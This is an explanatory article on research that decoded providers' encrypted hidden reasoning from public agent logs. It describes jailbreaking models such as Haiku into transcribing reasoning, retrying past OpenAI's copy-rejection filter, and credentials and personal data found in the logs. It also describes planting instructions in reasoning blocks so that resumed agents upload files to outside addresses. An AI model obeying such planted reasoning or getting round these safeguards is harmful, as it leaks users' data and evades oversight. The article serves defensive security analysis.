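Haiku 4.5 was the easiest to use. A simple jailbreak the researchers wrote by hand worked on reasoning from every Claude model they tried it on. Sometimes Haiku refused, repeated part of the request or replied that there was no reasoning to copy. The researchers filtered out these replies by searching for typical phrases.

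Google's decoder was a robotics model, which suggests that a provider has to consider its specialised products as well as its small ones. Its transcriptions had more errors than Haiku's. The researchers collected up to 20 transcriptions of each block, selected three and had Gemini 3.5 Flash combine them into one text.

Reasoning from OpenAI's models was the hardest to recover. The quality of the recovered text depended on the reasoning's length and which model had written it. For example, Luna did better with reasoning from GPT-5.6 Sol than from the older and smaller GPT-5-mini. OpenAI also seemed to have stronger measures against copying. For some blocks, mostly from mathematics and programming problems, its API rejected the request when the reply repeated too much of the original reasoning. The researchers got past this with many more attempts. They had Luna produce up to 50 versions of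 a block's contents, and used GPT-5.6 Terra when none of Luna's was good enough.

For Claude, the researchers also had an optional clean-up step in which Opus 4.8 merged several of Haiku's transcriptions. This step weakens their point about monitoring, because it sent recovered reasoning to one of the stronger models, where Anthropic might have noticed it. The basic attack used only Haiku, so it did not have this drawback.

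### How closely the lengths matched

Only the providers had the original reasoning, so the researchers judged the recovered text by its length. Anthropic says it charges for the full reasoning rather than the shorter summary, so the number of billed tokens indicates how long the hidden text is.

For the test, the team used 120 problems from Codeforces, a website that runs programming competitions. They gave the problems to each of the 17 source models in the table and decoded the blocks that came back. To measure the recovered text, they sent it to the API as ordinary input and noted how many tokens the provider counted. They then calculated a ratio for each block:

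*r* = tokens in the recovered text ÷ reasoning tokens billed for the original

Panfilov and colleagues report that the median ratio of the recovered text's length to the original's was 1.00 for each of the three providers. Between 82 and 89 percent of the recovered texts were within 5 percent of the original length.

The recovered text was also about five times as long as the summary the provider shows customers, so the decoder was producing much more than customers could already read.

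The models could generate at most 12,000 tokens, and the longest cases clustered at that limit. The test therefore provides little evidence about longer reasoning, such as a model might produce on a very hard problem.

### What a matching length proves

If decoded reasoning matches the original in length, that is good evidence that the decoder did not simply invent it. The models in the test produced anything from short notes to more than 10,000 tokens of reasoning, depending on the problem, and invented solutions, even plausible ones, would be unlikely to match those lengths consistently.

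The evidence is stronger for Claude than for OpenAI's and Google's models, because for those two providers the researchers used length both to select the texts and to judge them. For OpenAI, they kept the version whose length was closest to the billed length. For Google, they combined the three closest versions.

Selecting texts by length can make a poor decoder look good. Suppose a decoder invented all its text, and each version had a 5 percent chance of landing within 5 percent of the right length. If the researchers kept the closest of 50 independent versions, the result would pass the test 92 percent of the time, since 1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.92. With 20 versions, it would pass 64 percent of the time. The high scores for OpenAI and Google are therefore weak evidence on their own that the decoded texts are real, though other evidence suggests they were not invented. For Claude, the researchers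 describe removing refusals and other obvious failures but not choosing texts by length, and they say that Haiku's output was consistently close to the billed length.

Even without selection, a decoded text can match the original's length but not its wording, because the decoder might leave out one passage and add another, or replace the original phrases with its own. *EchoCoT* (Qu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found such texts using a different extraction method on three open models, where the original reasoning could be checked. Reworded texts of about the right length made up 7 to 11 percent of the failures, which works out to between 3 and 22 percent of all texts within 10 percent of the original length, depending on the model. The rates for the July attack could be higher or lower.

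### Evidence from the content

The recovered texts also suggest that Haiku was copying the reasoning rather than inventing it. The researchers ran Haiku at a setting that normally makes a model's output vary between attempts, yet its transcriptions of the same block were consistent. A model that made up a new solution each time would probably take different routes and make different mistakes.

Another check is to compare the recovered text with the provider's summary. In one case, Opus 4.8 had to find the area of a region in a problem from the AIME, an American mathematics competition. In the recovered text, the model starts with a guess that contains the number 225, abandons it and works out the correct area, 507√3. The provider's summary also gives 225 for the area before giving 507√3. Haiku should not have been able to copy the wrong number from the summary, because the server does not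 pass it to the model.

The researchers use this example to criticise the summary for presenting a discarded guess as a result. The example is also some of the best evidence that the recovered text was real. Two correct solutions to the same problem will have many numbers in common, but the same wrong number is unlikely to appear in both by chance.

In another test, the researchers asked GPT-5 to think in depth about an obscure topic in chemistry but to answer only "Ready". Luna then recovered a long text in which GPT-5 considers several topics and works through the details. The text was as long as the bill indicated, and the visible answer could not have helped Luna write it. Much of the text consists of clipped, ungrammatical phrases, a style that other researchers had already reported in the hidden reasoning of OpenAI's models. A model inventing an explanation for a reader would more likely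 have written ordinary sentences.

OpenAI's rejections support the same conclusion. If the API rejected replies for repeating the original reasoning, as the researchers inferred from its behaviour, then the rejected replies must have contained real passages from that reasoning. OpenAI has not confirmed how the check worked.

The researchers also tested the method on logs where they already knew some of the hidden facts. ClawBench, a test of agents that carry out everyday tasks on websites, gives every agent the details of an invented person called Alex Green. The team decoded public logs from 75 runs by Claude Opus 4.7 and 81 by GPT-5.5, and found the name and street address in the reasoning of both models. Other details, such as the password, appeared only in Opus's reasoning. GPT-5.5 may never have written the password in its reasoning, so its absence does not mean that the decoding failed.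 The test shows that specific facts could survive the process intact, but not what share of them did.

Together, these checks make it very likely that the researchers recovered real reasoning, though it is less certain that they recovered the exact wording. In their shorter account, Panfilov and colleagues write that "the recovered text can be treated as the original". They are more careful in their paper, where they write that they could not completely verify every token without the original. This uncertainty matters most for passwords and keys, because a single wrong character makes them useless, while a reader can still follow an argument with a few words changed.

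### Limits of the July tests

The fidelity test used only programming problems, and the researchers did not repeat it on the agent logs they later searched for private data. Those logs were probably harder to decode accurately. About three quarters of the 315,320 blocks came from OpenAI's models, the most difficult of the three families to decode, and the team made at most 10 attempts at each of those blocks instead of 50. The 82 to 89 percent range may therefore be too high for the logs.

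The results also apply only to the APIs as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google ran them in early July 2026. The providers can change their encryption and their rules for accepting blocks without notice, so the compatibility results could have been different a few weeks earlier.

Other researchers can no longer repeat the measurements by the same method, because the attacks had stopped working by August, although people later found ways around some of the repairs. The team spent $30,000 on API access to recover the texts, and outsiders can inspect only part of the set. Only the providers, which hold the keys, could settle how accurate the texts are, by decrypting the same blocks and comparing the results. None has published such a comparison.

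## The passwords, keys and personal data found in 6,708 public logs

Panfilov and colleagues recovered text from the 315,320 reasoning blocks in the 6,708 sessions they had collected from GitHub and Hugging Face, to see what a stranger could learn from published agent logs. OpenAI's models wrote 237,209 of these blocks and Anthropic's wrote the other 78,111. The results therefore include no Gemini reasoning, although the researchers list Gemini among the models whose logs they collected.

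Some of the logs recorded developers doing their own work. Others came from benchmarks, in which agents carry out set tasks, sometimes for an invented person. An invented passport number looks just like a real one, so several of the study's figures depend on whether they include the benchmark logs.

### How the researchers searched the text

The researchers used language models to search the recovered text in two stages. In the first, Claude Haiku 4.5 read each block, quoted anything that should not be public and put it in a category, such as password, home address or file path. It flagged 76,778 items in 27,165 blocks, or 8.6 percent of all blocks.

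Haiku flagged 15.7 percent of the Claude blocks and 6.3 percent of the OpenAI blocks. The Claude sessions may have involved more private data, or the scan may have missed items in the clipped phrases OpenAI's models use. The researchers also found OpenAI's blocks harder to decode, so the decoded text may be missing some items.

The scan was meant to miss as little as possible, so it picked up a lot of harmless text. About 84 percent of the items were file paths, web addresses and reference numbers. Others were dummy keys like those programmers put in examples, or setting names without their values.

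A model then checked the flagged items and kept those that looked real. It was instructed to judge each item by its form. An API key, the secret code a program uses to identify itself to a service, had to match a known pattern and look random. A password had to be a specific string that gave access to a named service or device. The model was supposed to reject dummy values, file paths and network addresses that work only inside a private network.

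Two of the rules pushed the count up. The model had to call any item it was unsure about real, and when it received several values together, it had to call them all real if one was.

This check covered only 6,950 of the 27,165 flagged blocks, and the model judged that 1,028 of those contained at least one real item. Panfilov and colleagues do not explain why they left out the other 20,215. If real items were equally common in those, about 4,000 blocks in total would contain one, or 1.3 percent of all blocks instead of the 0.3 percent the researchers report. That estimate is probably too high if they skipped the blocks in which the scan had found only paths and reference numbers.

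The researchers do not describe systematically comparing the models' labels with human judgement, so the error rate is unknown. Their ClawBench test did not measure how often the checking model flagged a harmless string as a secret.

### What the logs contained

The check left 2,194 items, or 941 after removing duplicates. Of those 941, 704 came from genuine user sessions, meaning logs that were not from benchmarks.

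| Type of item | All logs | Genuine user sessions | Found only in the reasoning (genuine sessions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| API keys | 69 | 62 | 11 |
| Passwords | 72 | 33 | 2 |
| Access tokens | 30 | 24 | 3 |
| Private keys | 11 | 7 | 0 |
| **All credentials** | **182** | **126** | **16** |
| Names | 173 | 130 | 4 |
| Postal addresses | 87 | 36 | 5 |
| Email addresses | 72 | 30 | 3 |
| Phone numbers | 10 | 4 | 0 |
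| Dates of birth | 9 | 3 | 1 |
| Payment cards | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Government ID numbers | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| **All personal data** | **367** | **204** | **13** |
| File and repository paths | 281 | 279 | 24 |
| Other technical identifiers | 82 | 72 | 6 |
| **All technical identifiers** | **363** | **351** | **30** |
| **Other** | **29** | **23** | **5** |
| **Total** | **941** | **704** | **64** |

An access token is a code that keeps a user or program logged in to a service. A private key is a file that proves its holder's identity, for example when a programmer connects to a server.

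Panfilov and colleagues also give a total of 912 for all the logs, which counts credentials (182), personal data (367) and technical identifiers (363) but not the 29 items they classed as "other". Their total of 704 for genuine user sessions includes "other" items, so the two are not directly comparable. Without those items, excluding the benchmark logs reduces the total from 912 to 681.

The totals in the paper's abstract, 367 pieces of personal data and 182 credentials, include benchmark logs. Genuine user sessions contained 204 of the pieces of personal data and 126 of the credentials. The remaining 44 percent of the personal data and 31 percent of the credentials appeared only in benchmark logs, as did all nine payment cards. The researchers acknowledge that some of the items in the benchmark logs may be real, because people who run benchmarks sometimes use their own accounts and keys.

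The figure of 704 also overstates the harm because it includes 279 file or repository paths, without which the total is 425. The checking model should have rejected these paths, but may have accepted them because they were grouped with a real secret. A path can reveal a username or the name of a confidential project, but it rarely gives anyone access to anything.

Some names are also more sensitive than others. In one of the researchers' examples, a programmer's name comes from the record of a code change, which is often public anyway. In another, an agent is working through the names, treatments and charges of a hair salon's customers, who had probably never heard of the log.

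### From 0.3 percent of blocks to 4.9 percent of sessions

The 1,028 leaking blocks are 0.3 percent of all blocks, but they came from 328 sessions, or 4.9 percent of all sessions. The second percentage is higher because a session contains about 47 blocks on average and counts as leaking if even one of them leaks.

If leaks occurred at random, the expected share of sessions with at least one would be even higher. The chance that a given block leaks is 1,028 ÷ 315,320, or about 0.00326. For a session of 47 blocks, the chance of at least one leak would then be:

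1 − (1 − 0.00326)⁴⁷ ≈ 0.14

At that rate, about 950 of the 6,708 sessions would have leaked something, nearly three times the number the researchers found, so the leaks must cluster in certain sessions. Sessions that leaked had about three leaking blocks on average.

Session length could explain some of the clustering, since a very long session has more chances to leak. But length alone would account for it only if the blocks were distributed very unevenly, for example if one session in twenty contained almost all of them. The agent's task is a more likely explanation. An agent setting up a database needs the password at several steps and may write it down each time, while an agent correcting spelling mistakes may never see a password.

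Both percentages appear to include benchmark logs, and a session could count because it contained an invented address. The 4.9 percent is therefore not the share of developers who exposed a password or key.

### How secrets get into the reasoning

Most of the secrets in the examples that Panfilov and colleagues published seem to come from the user's messages or from files the agent was working with. One agent considers copying database usernames and passwords it has already seen into a settings file. Another finds an access key in a web page's code and notes that it can use the key to request job listings. A third works out how to connect to a database whose address includes the password. In each case the agent needed the secret to do what the user had asked.

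Models also copy secrets into their hidden reasoning while working out how to avoid repeating them. In one session, a user pasted an API key into the conversation. Claude Haiku 4.5's hidden reasoning included the key, a note that the user had exposed it, and a reminder not to repeat it in the answer. Even if the answer left the key out, the reasoning block contained another copy.

The researchers identify requests to clean up a session or project as a recurring cause of leaks, although they do not say how many leaks came from such requests. Suppose a developer asks an agent to remove all the passwords and keys from a project before it is published. The agent reads the files, lists in its reasoning what it has to delete, and replaces each secret with a dummy value. The developer then checks the files and publishes them. If the developer also publishes the agent log, the reasoning block contains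 the list of everything the agent removed.

In one such case, GPT-5.2 Codex, an OpenAI programming model, repeated the API keys it had to remove before its user published a repository on GitHub. Such a list is especially useful to a thief because the agent has already separated the secrets from the rest of the project.

### Earlier evidence from readable reasoning

Some companies release models whose reasoning anyone can read, and researchers had already found that these models restate private data. *Leaky Thoughts* (Tommaso Green, Gubri and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 20 profiles of invented people, each listing 26 facts such as age and health conditions. The researchers asked models whether they should share each fact in each of eight situations, such as booking a restaurant table, which made 4,160 prompts.

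The instructions required the models to use placeholders for private data in their reasoning, for example "<name>" instead of the person's name. Seven of the eight reasoning models used a placeholder in about 1 percent of cases or fewer, and the eighth, DeepSeek-R1, did so in 5 percent. The models wrote out at least one private fact in 19 to 78 percent of cases, depending on the model.

To find out why private data leaked, Green and colleagues read 100 pieces of reasoning that contained it. They attributed about 75 percent of the leaks to simple recollection. For example, a model deciding whether to reveal someone's age begins by writing down the age. In roughly another 17 percent of the leaks, the model recalled several facts in the same way.

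Longer reasoning contained private data more often, even as the answers improved. When the researchers increased the reasoning of three models from 175 to 1,050 tokens, the share of answers without an inappropriate disclosure rose by about 10 percentage points. The share of reasoning texts that contained private data also rose, by about 12 points, which a user who saw only the answers would not have noticed.

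The researchers also tried replacing private data in the reasoning with placeholders before the model wrote its answer. On average, the models then shared about 8 percentage points less of the information they were supposed to share. DeepSeek-R1 was an exception and did slightly better.

These rates are far higher than the 0.3 percent in the public logs, but the two studies measured different things. Every prompt in *Leaky Thoughts* contained private data and asked about it directly, whereas many steps in a programming session involve no secrets. *Leaky Thoughts* also tested only open models. It shows that models restate private data in their reasoning and that instructions do little to stop this, but its rates cannot be used to predict how often Claude or GPT will restate a password.

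More recent models still do this. Otroshi Shahreza (2026), in *Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages*, gave models the records of three invented people and told them to disclose personal data only to the person it concerned. In one example, the Swiss model Apertus 8B wrote another patient's social security number in its reasoning, then wrote that it must politely refuse to give it.

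Otroshi Shahreza found that protected data sometimes appeared in the reasoning but not in the answer in all four families of reasoning models studied. This happened in 3 to 49 percent of complete replies, depending on the model. An extra instruction not to repeat personal data in the reasoning made no significant difference. One small model, Olmo 3 7B Think, restated protected records in up to 32 percent of its replies to questions unrelated to personal data.

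Since instructions have so little effect, another option is to train models not to write such data down, as *Chain-of-Sanitized-Thoughts* aims to do. If that worked, reasoning blocks would contain fewer secrets to recover.

### The 64 items missing from the visible text

Panfilov and colleagues checked whether each of the 704 items from genuine user sessions also appeared in the readable part of its log. They found 640 there, which anyone could have read without decoding a block. The other 64, or 9 percent, appeared only in the hidden reasoning and included 16 credentials, 13 pieces of personal data and 24 file paths.

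The researchers offer two explanations. The user may have deleted the item from the visible text before publishing the log, but could not delete it from the block. Or the item may have come from the model's memory. Some agents keep notes from earlier sessions and give them to the model at the start of a new one, so the reasoning can mention something the user never typed in that session.

Decoding errors could also have produced some of the 64. If the decoder model got one character of an API key wrong, the result would not match the correct key in the visible text, and the researchers would have counted it as found only in the reasoning. The same mismatch could occur if a model wrote a date or an address in a different format from the original.

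Eleven of the 62 API keys (18 percent) were missing from the visible text, compared with two of the 33 passwords. Copying errors could explain the difference, because API keys are long random strings that are easy to copy wrongly. Users may also have deleted more of the API keys, which follow known patterns and so are easier than passwords to find and delete automatically. None of the seven private keys was missing, although private keys are usually longer still. That counts slightly against copying errors, but there were only seven.

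Decoding the blocks in this sample exposed at most 16 credentials that were not already readable. Panfilov and colleagues argue that the 9 percent is not the main concern, because all 62 API keys would have stayed in the reasoning blocks even if every user had removed them from the visible text. This is a fair point about people who remove secrets before publishing their logs, but most of the people in the sample whose secrets leaked had left them in the visible text.

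### Whether the keys still worked

In Taiwan, 葉 (2026) reported in *AI模型「內在思維」漏洞曝光 資安專家揭大廠加密瑕疵* that the 62 API keys were still valid, but Panfilov and colleagues describe no test of whether any key worked. They told the checking model to ignore statements that a key was expired, revoked or only for testing. The 62 are therefore strings that looked like real keys, and some may not have worked when the researchers found them.

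The researchers' wording may have caused the confusion. They describe the keys in the GPT-5.2 Codex example as "live credentials" and mention a "live database URL" in their shorter account. In the excerpt with that account, "live" seems to distinguish a database in real use from a copy on the developer's computer, and does not show that anyone tried the password.

To test a key, the researchers would have had to use a stranger's credential by sending it to the service that issued it. Some security companies count only credentials that work. *Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of HuggingFace Training Data for Secrets* (Ayrey, 2026) describes how the firm Truffle Security searched every public dataset on Hugging Face. The search found 221,303 distinct working credentials in 6,003 datasets.

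That search makes it plausible that some of the 62 keys worked, since people do publish working keys and leave them online, but it can't show how many. Public datasets contain more than a thousand times as many working credentials as the credentials Panfilov and colleagues recovered from all their logs.

The researchers call their search a targeted demonstration, not a full audit of published logs. They expect private logs to contain more secrets, because companies' agents handle sensitive data that the companies would never deliberately publish. This seems likely, but the study examined no private logs. Its percentages apply only to the sessions the team happened to collect, and the rates for public logs in general could be higher or lower.

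### How the researchers handled the data

Panfilov and colleagues read strangers' secrets without permission, although the strangers had published the logs themselves. They did the decoding and labelling in an isolated environment, and write that they deleted all the recovered secrets after the models had classified them and the team had counted the results. They must have kept some of the text, because the paper prints short excerpts from real sessions with parts of the sensitive values masked.

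Before publishing, the researchers gave their preliminary findings to the model providers, Hugging Face and Microsoft, which owns GitHub, so that those companies could reduce the immediate risk to the people affected. They do not describe contacting those people individually, so someone who had published a log and received no warning could not assume the log was safe.

Deleting the secrets limited the harm the study itself could do, but it made the results harder to check, because other researchers can't review the labels on the deleted items.

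## Risks to people who publish or resume agent logs

A developer can remove every readable password from an agent log and still publish those passwords inside the log's encrypted reasoning blocks. People clean logs by searching for known secrets, running a scanner or reading the text through. None of these methods works on text that only the provider can decrypt.

### Why redaction misses the blocks

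Redaction replaces a sensitive string with a harmless marker. In ordinary text, a program can do this simply by searching for a password, which looks the same wherever it occurs. Encryption turns the password into different random-looking characters each time, so the search can't find it.

The owner of the log cannot check the block by hand either. Panfilov and colleagues point out that even a user who knows about the danger can only delete the whole block. Removing just a password would not work, because the server rejects a block if even one bit has changed.

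Redaction tools also cannot search encrypted reasoning for secrets. *pi-redactor*, an extension for the coding agent Pi, replaces strings the user has listed before the model receives them, so a listed password should never get into the reasoning. But if the user adds the password after the model has already reasoned about it, the extension leaves the existing reasoning block alone, because any change would invalidate it. According to the extension's documentation, encrypted reasoning has "no meaningful text to scan". *opentraces* searches every field of a log for keys and personal data before publishing it, but cannot find them inside encrypted text. It comes with a warning that "no redaction is perfect".

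### One log, from session to publication

Suppose an open-source developer uses Pi with a Claude model to find out why the map on a project's website has stopped loading. The agent opens a settings file that contains the API key for the map service. It repeats the key in its hidden reasoning, noting that it may have expired, then runs a test command that includes the key. The log now contains the key in the file's contents, in a reasoning block and in the command.

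The developer wants to share the log and cleans it with *pi-share-hf*, a tool by the programmer badlogic. The tool first replaces every exact copy of the secrets the developer has listed. It then runs TruffleHog, a program that detects likely credentials, and holds back any session in which TruffleHog finds one. After that, a language model checks a plain-text transcript for remaining sensitive data. The tool uploads only sessions that pass every check.

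| Stage | Key in the readable text | Key in the reasoning block |
|---|---|---|
| The agent opens the settings file | Yes | Not yet |
| The agent reasons about the key and runs its test | Yes, now in two places | Yes |
| The tool replaces the listed secrets | No | Yes |
| TruffleHog scans the result and finds nothing | No | Yes |
| A language model approves the transcript | No | Yes |
| The developer uploads the log | No | Yes |

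The table assumes that the tool leaves reasoning blocks in the file. badlogic describes no step that removes them.

This careful procedure would protect the developer from anyone who only reads the log, but in July 2026 it would not have protected them from someone who could get the block decoded. Asking the agent to clean up the session could have put the key into another block.

### Who is exposed

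Reasoning blocks accumulate on a developer's computer during ordinary work. On 25 August 2026, a developer who writes in Japanese as jqit_suwa searched 91 log files that Claude Code had saved on one machine. The search found 5,419 reasoning blocks in 73 of the files, taking up 19.6 megabytes. Half the blocks were shorter than about 1,900 characters, but the longest had 318,492. If the blocks use the common encoding that stores three bytes in four characters, they could hold nearly 15 million characters of reasoning, or more than two million English words. The developer could not read any of it. A recount while the developer was writing an article about the search found 13 more blocks.

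None of these logs was in the developer's shared code, but jqit_suwa attributed this to luck, because a different folder or another computer's settings could have put them there. According to the article, developers can accidentally leak such logs by uploading a whole project folder that contains them or by attaching one to a bug report to show what went wrong.

Open-source developers also publish logs to show others how they work or to provide training data. Their logs are the easiest for strangers to find.

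Researchers who publish benchmark runs release raw logs so that others can check the results, and any editing may look suspicious. They can remove the encrypted reasoning blocks and say that they have done so. Readers who do not break the encryption cannot read the blocks anyway, so they lose only the ability to resume the run with its reasoning intact.

Companies mostly keep their transcripts private, but sometimes store them in more than one place. TechTalks' *The silent data leak hidden inside encrypted reasoning traces of frontier AI models* explains that developers often send whole requests and responses to internal dashboards and evaluation services. Many companies run data-loss-prevention software, which searches files for confidential material before they leave the network, but it cannot search the encrypted reasoning blocks. The article wrongly describes all 64 items that appeared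 only in hidden reasoning as credentials, when only 16 were.

Nobody has measured how much the blocks in private logs contain. Panfilov's team studied only public logs and assume that private ones hold more. They go further in their shorter account, writing that teams whose agents work on live systems or critical infrastructure are "at much higher risk of exposure".

A company's agents probably handle more passwords than the average published session contains, so each log would be worth more to a thief, but a private log is much harder to get than a public one. The people best placed to exploit a company's logs may be those who can already open them, such as a contractor who maintains the dashboard but is not supposed to know the database password. A provider's check that a reasoning block came from the right organisation would not, by itself, stop an employee of that organisation from misusing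 it.

### Instructions hidden in a shared log

A stranger's log can also harm the person who downloads and resumes it. Resuming the run sends its reasoning blocks to the provider from that person's account, and an attacker could prepare a block to cause harm this way.

This is a form of prompt injection, in which an attacker puts an instruction into material that a model will read, such as a web page or an email. Anyone who examines the material closely can see an ordinary injection, but neither the victim nor the victim's monitoring software can read one in a reasoning block.

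Only the provider can encrypt and authenticate a block, but an attacker can give a model an instruction, let the model reason about it, and keep the block that comes back. That block is genuine, so its authentication tag is valid. The attacker then publishes a log containing the block. When the victim resumes the session, the server decrypts the block and gives the text to the model as the model's own earlier thinking.

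In the first of two tests, Panfilov and colleagues told OpenAI's o4-mini to send a backup copy of any presentation it worked on to an outside web address, and kept the resulting block of hidden reasoning. They then added the block to a conversation in which they asked GPT-5.6 Sol for a script to put a thank-you slide at the end of a presentation. Sol's script added the slide and also uploaded the presentation to the outside address.

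The second test was closer to a real attack on someone who resumes a log. The researchers took a long PostTrainBench session in which Claude Opus 4.7 was the agent. They had Claude Haiku 4.5 reason about an instruction to record the research methods in a text file and upload it after every update, then inserted Haiku's reasoning block near the end of the session. When they resumed the session, Opus 4.7 uploaded the file after each update.

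The tests show that a planted thought can carry over to a stronger model and, in the first test, also to an unrelated task. The researchers do not report how many attempts they made or how many failed, so the tests do not show how reliably this works. They also warn that an instruction could tell the model to spread the malicious block to other sessions, but they describe no test of that.

The programmer Simon Willison concluded from the paper that models are "much more likely to follow instructions" that reach them through their own reasoning. The two tests can't establish this, because they didn't compare how often the model followed the same instruction in a visible message. The conclusion still seems plausible, since an instruction in the model's reasoning looks like a decision the model has already made.

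The researchers also write that the attack leaves nothing in plain text for a monitor to catch, but only the instruction is hidden. In the first test, the upload was part of the script that Sol gave the user. In the second, the agent had to use a tool to upload the file, and a monitor watching its tool use or network traffic could have noticed. A person who read every command would have a fair chance of stopping the attack, but people often use agents for long tasks to avoid doing that.

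No one has publicly reported finding a block with planted instructions in a real log. This is weak evidence that none exist, because victims could not read the blocks. The researchers decoded more than 300,000 blocks, but they describe searching the text only for private data.

### What developers can do

Panfilov and colleagues mainly advise removing all reasoning blocks before publishing a log if the agent had access to anything secret or private. Removing the blocks from every log is usually easier than deciding which sessions were harmless, particularly when the agent can bring in notes from earlier sessions. This gets rid of everything the owner could not check, but it leaves passwords in the readable text, where most of the secrets in the public logs also appeared, so that text still needs the ordinary cleaning.

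If the hidden reasoning is stripped from a log, nobody can resume the run with its original reasoning. If the log stops halfway through a turn that uses tools, some models may not continue it, and the person resuming it would have to begin a new turn. Publishers who want to be able to resume the run themselves can keep the original file private and share a stripped copy.

Anyone who has already shared a log with its blocks should first replace every password, key and access token the agent could have seen. In their shorter account, Panfilov and colleagues advise treating such a log as a possible disclosure of everything the model reasoned about, including material the publisher could not see and so could not remove. Once the owner cancels an old key, copies of it no longer work. Replacing credentials is also the only step that works without knowing whether anyone decoded the block. It does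 not work for names, addresses or medical details, which people cannot replace.

Deleting the public copy comes second, because it only reduces how many people can find the log from then on. Code repositories normally keep earlier versions of a file, so a log deleted from the latest version remains in the project's history. Other people may also have copied the log without the publisher knowing, as Panfilov's team did, or included it in a dataset.

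The safest way to use a stranger's log is to read it without resuming it. Someone who has to continue the work can first delete the hidden reasoning blocks, along with any instructions in them, and have the model start again from the readable record. That record may still contain an ordinary prompt injection, so it also makes sense to run the agent without access to private files or valuable accounts. This limits what the agent could send out if it followed an attacker's instruction.

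### Blocks that strangers have already copied

A provider makes repairs on its own servers, so a repair can protect old blocks as well as new ones. The July attack stopped working even on blocks that thieves had already downloaded. But the repair could not undo earlier decoding. Green publicly described replay between accounts in May, and OpenAI found other people extracting hidden reasoning in July, so someone may have decoded the hidden reasoning in any log that was online during those months.

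The copied blocks also remain on other people's computers. They may become readable again if an attacker finds a way past the repair. Xint found a way past OpenAI's repair in October. According to Panfilov and colleagues, adding a user or conversation identifier to new blocks does not protect old ones, which were made without it. Old blocks become permanently unreadable only if the provider retires the key that protects them.

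Training models not to copy out their reasoning may protect the secrets in a log, but a model could still follow instructions planted in that reasoning. A check that keeps reasoning blocks from other accounts or conversations away from the model prevents both problems. In their shorter account, Panfilov and colleagues report that none of the attacks they describe still works, but the paper's reproducibility statement covers only the extraction of reasoning.

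Such checks have made it harder to resume another person's log. If the new account or model cannot use a reasoning block, Anthropic's server leaves it out without returning an error. Claude then answers without it, so the person resuming the log may not notice that the reasoning is missing. The extent of the newer protection depends on the model and, according to Anthropic's notice to customers, on whether the account was created before 31 August 2026.

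In February, Kankute and colleagues found that OpenAI sometimes refused such blocks with an error. Schmalbach's *Chinese Codex API Resellers Have a New Problem* describes the same problem among people who buy cheap Codex access from resellers. A reseller spreads its customers' requests over many ChatGPT accounts, and some customers who switched channels mid-conversation had to abandon the conversation and start a new one. A stranger's account is therefore less likely than it was in July to be able to use the blocks in a published log, so there is less reason to leave them in.

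### The hosting platforms

The researchers warned Hugging Face and Microsoft, which owns GitHub, before they published. Neither company appears to have announced a search for exposed blocks, a warning to the people affected or a change to its upload process.

In April, Hugging Face's *Agent Traces on the Hub* (2026) invited users to upload complete session logs "as-is", with no preprocessing. The site recognises the log format and labels the dataset, which helps other researchers find it and would help thieves find it just as easily.

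By late July, Hugging Face's guide to the feature, *Agent Traces*, was more cautious. It warned that logs can contain secrets, private code and personal data, and advised users to review and redact them, or keep them private if unsure what was inside. It recommended *pi-share-hf* for logs from Pi. But it did not mention encrypted reasoning, so a user could have followed all of this advice and still published a key in an encrypted block. The guide also suggested a type of storage that lets users upload each session as it finishes, which leaves less opportunity to check it.

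GitHub already searches for exposed credentials. In June, GitHub's *Making secret scanning more trustworthy* described work with Microsoft to reduce false alarms, which should help with keys in readable text but not with keys inside encrypted blocks. Because these blocks have a recognisable format, both sites could find them without decrypting them and offer to remove them before a log becomes public.

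## What recovered reasoning is worth to someone copying a model

Even a reasoning block that contains no password can be valuable to a competitor, which can train its own model on it. Its value depends on how much more a model learns from the reasoning than from the answers any customer can buy, and on how much the reasoning costs to recover.

### Why reasoning teaches more than answers

In distillation, researchers call the model that supplies the text the teacher and the model in training the student. The student receives a question and predicts the teacher's text one token at a time. After each prediction, the training software adjusts the student to make the teacher's actual next token more likely. If the text contains only an answer, *y*, to a question, *x*, training reduces this quantity:

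−log *p*(*y* | *x*)

Here *p*(*y* | *x*) is the probability the student gives to the teacher's answer. If the text also contains reasoning steps *r*₁ to *r*ₙ, training reduces a sum with a term for every step:

−log *p*(*r*₁ | *x*) − log *p*(*r*₂ | *x*, *r*₁) − … − log *p*(*y* | *x*, *r*₁, …, *r*ₙ)

On the earlier question about the largest prime divisor of 8,139,881, a student that sees only the answer has to get from the question to 5003 in one step, and may learn little more than that the answers to such questions are prime. A student that sees the reasoning can copy the procedure of trying small primes, dividing by 1627 when it fits, and checking whether the quotient is prime. Each step is fairly easy to predict from the one before, and the procedure also works for other numbers.

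### Reasoning reconstructed from answers and summaries

A competitor may not need the teacher's real reasoning. Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2026), in *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces*, trained a model to make up plausible reasoning from what a provider does show its customers. They call the method trace inversion, and it has three stages:

1. An open model, whose reasoning anyone can read, solves 10,000 problems. Another model condenses its reasoning into summaries that resemble a commercial provider's. The researchers then train an inversion model to write out the full reasoning when it receives only the problem, the summary and the answer.
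2. The researchers send 10,000 different problems to the commercial model and collect its answers and summaries. The inversion model writes reasoning to go with each of them.
3. The researchers train a student on the invented reasoning, followed by the commercial model's answer.

The commercial model was OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini, whose summaries were typically about a quarter as long as its hidden reasoning. Zhang and colleagues could not compare their reconstructions with the hidden original, so they tested the inversion model on DeepSeek-R1, an open model. R1's real reasoning averaged 6,131 tokens per problem, and the reconstructions averaged 4,972. The reconstructions scored 53 on a word-overlap scale from 0 to 100. An ordinary model given the same material and asked to write the reasoning scored 35, so some of the overlap comes from discussing the same problem.

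The reconstructions were therefore far from exact copies, but student models still learned from them. All the results below use reasoning reconstructed from GPT-5.4 mini's output. Panfilov and colleagues cite the result in the top row, and the other two come from the introduction to the current version of Zhang and colleagues' paper.

| Student | Test | Text used for comparison | Score with that text | Score with reconstructed reasoning |
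|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | MATH500, competition mathematics | GPT-5.4 mini's answers | 68.4% | 76.0% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | MATH500 | GPT-5.4 mini's answers and summaries | 16.4% | 52.4% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | JEEBench, physics, chemistry and mathematics | A small open model's own reasoning | 19.7% | 31.6% |

The JEEBench result suggests that the student learned something from GPT-5.4 mini and not just from the open model used to train the inversion model. That open model was small and weak, and the student learned much less from its reasoning.

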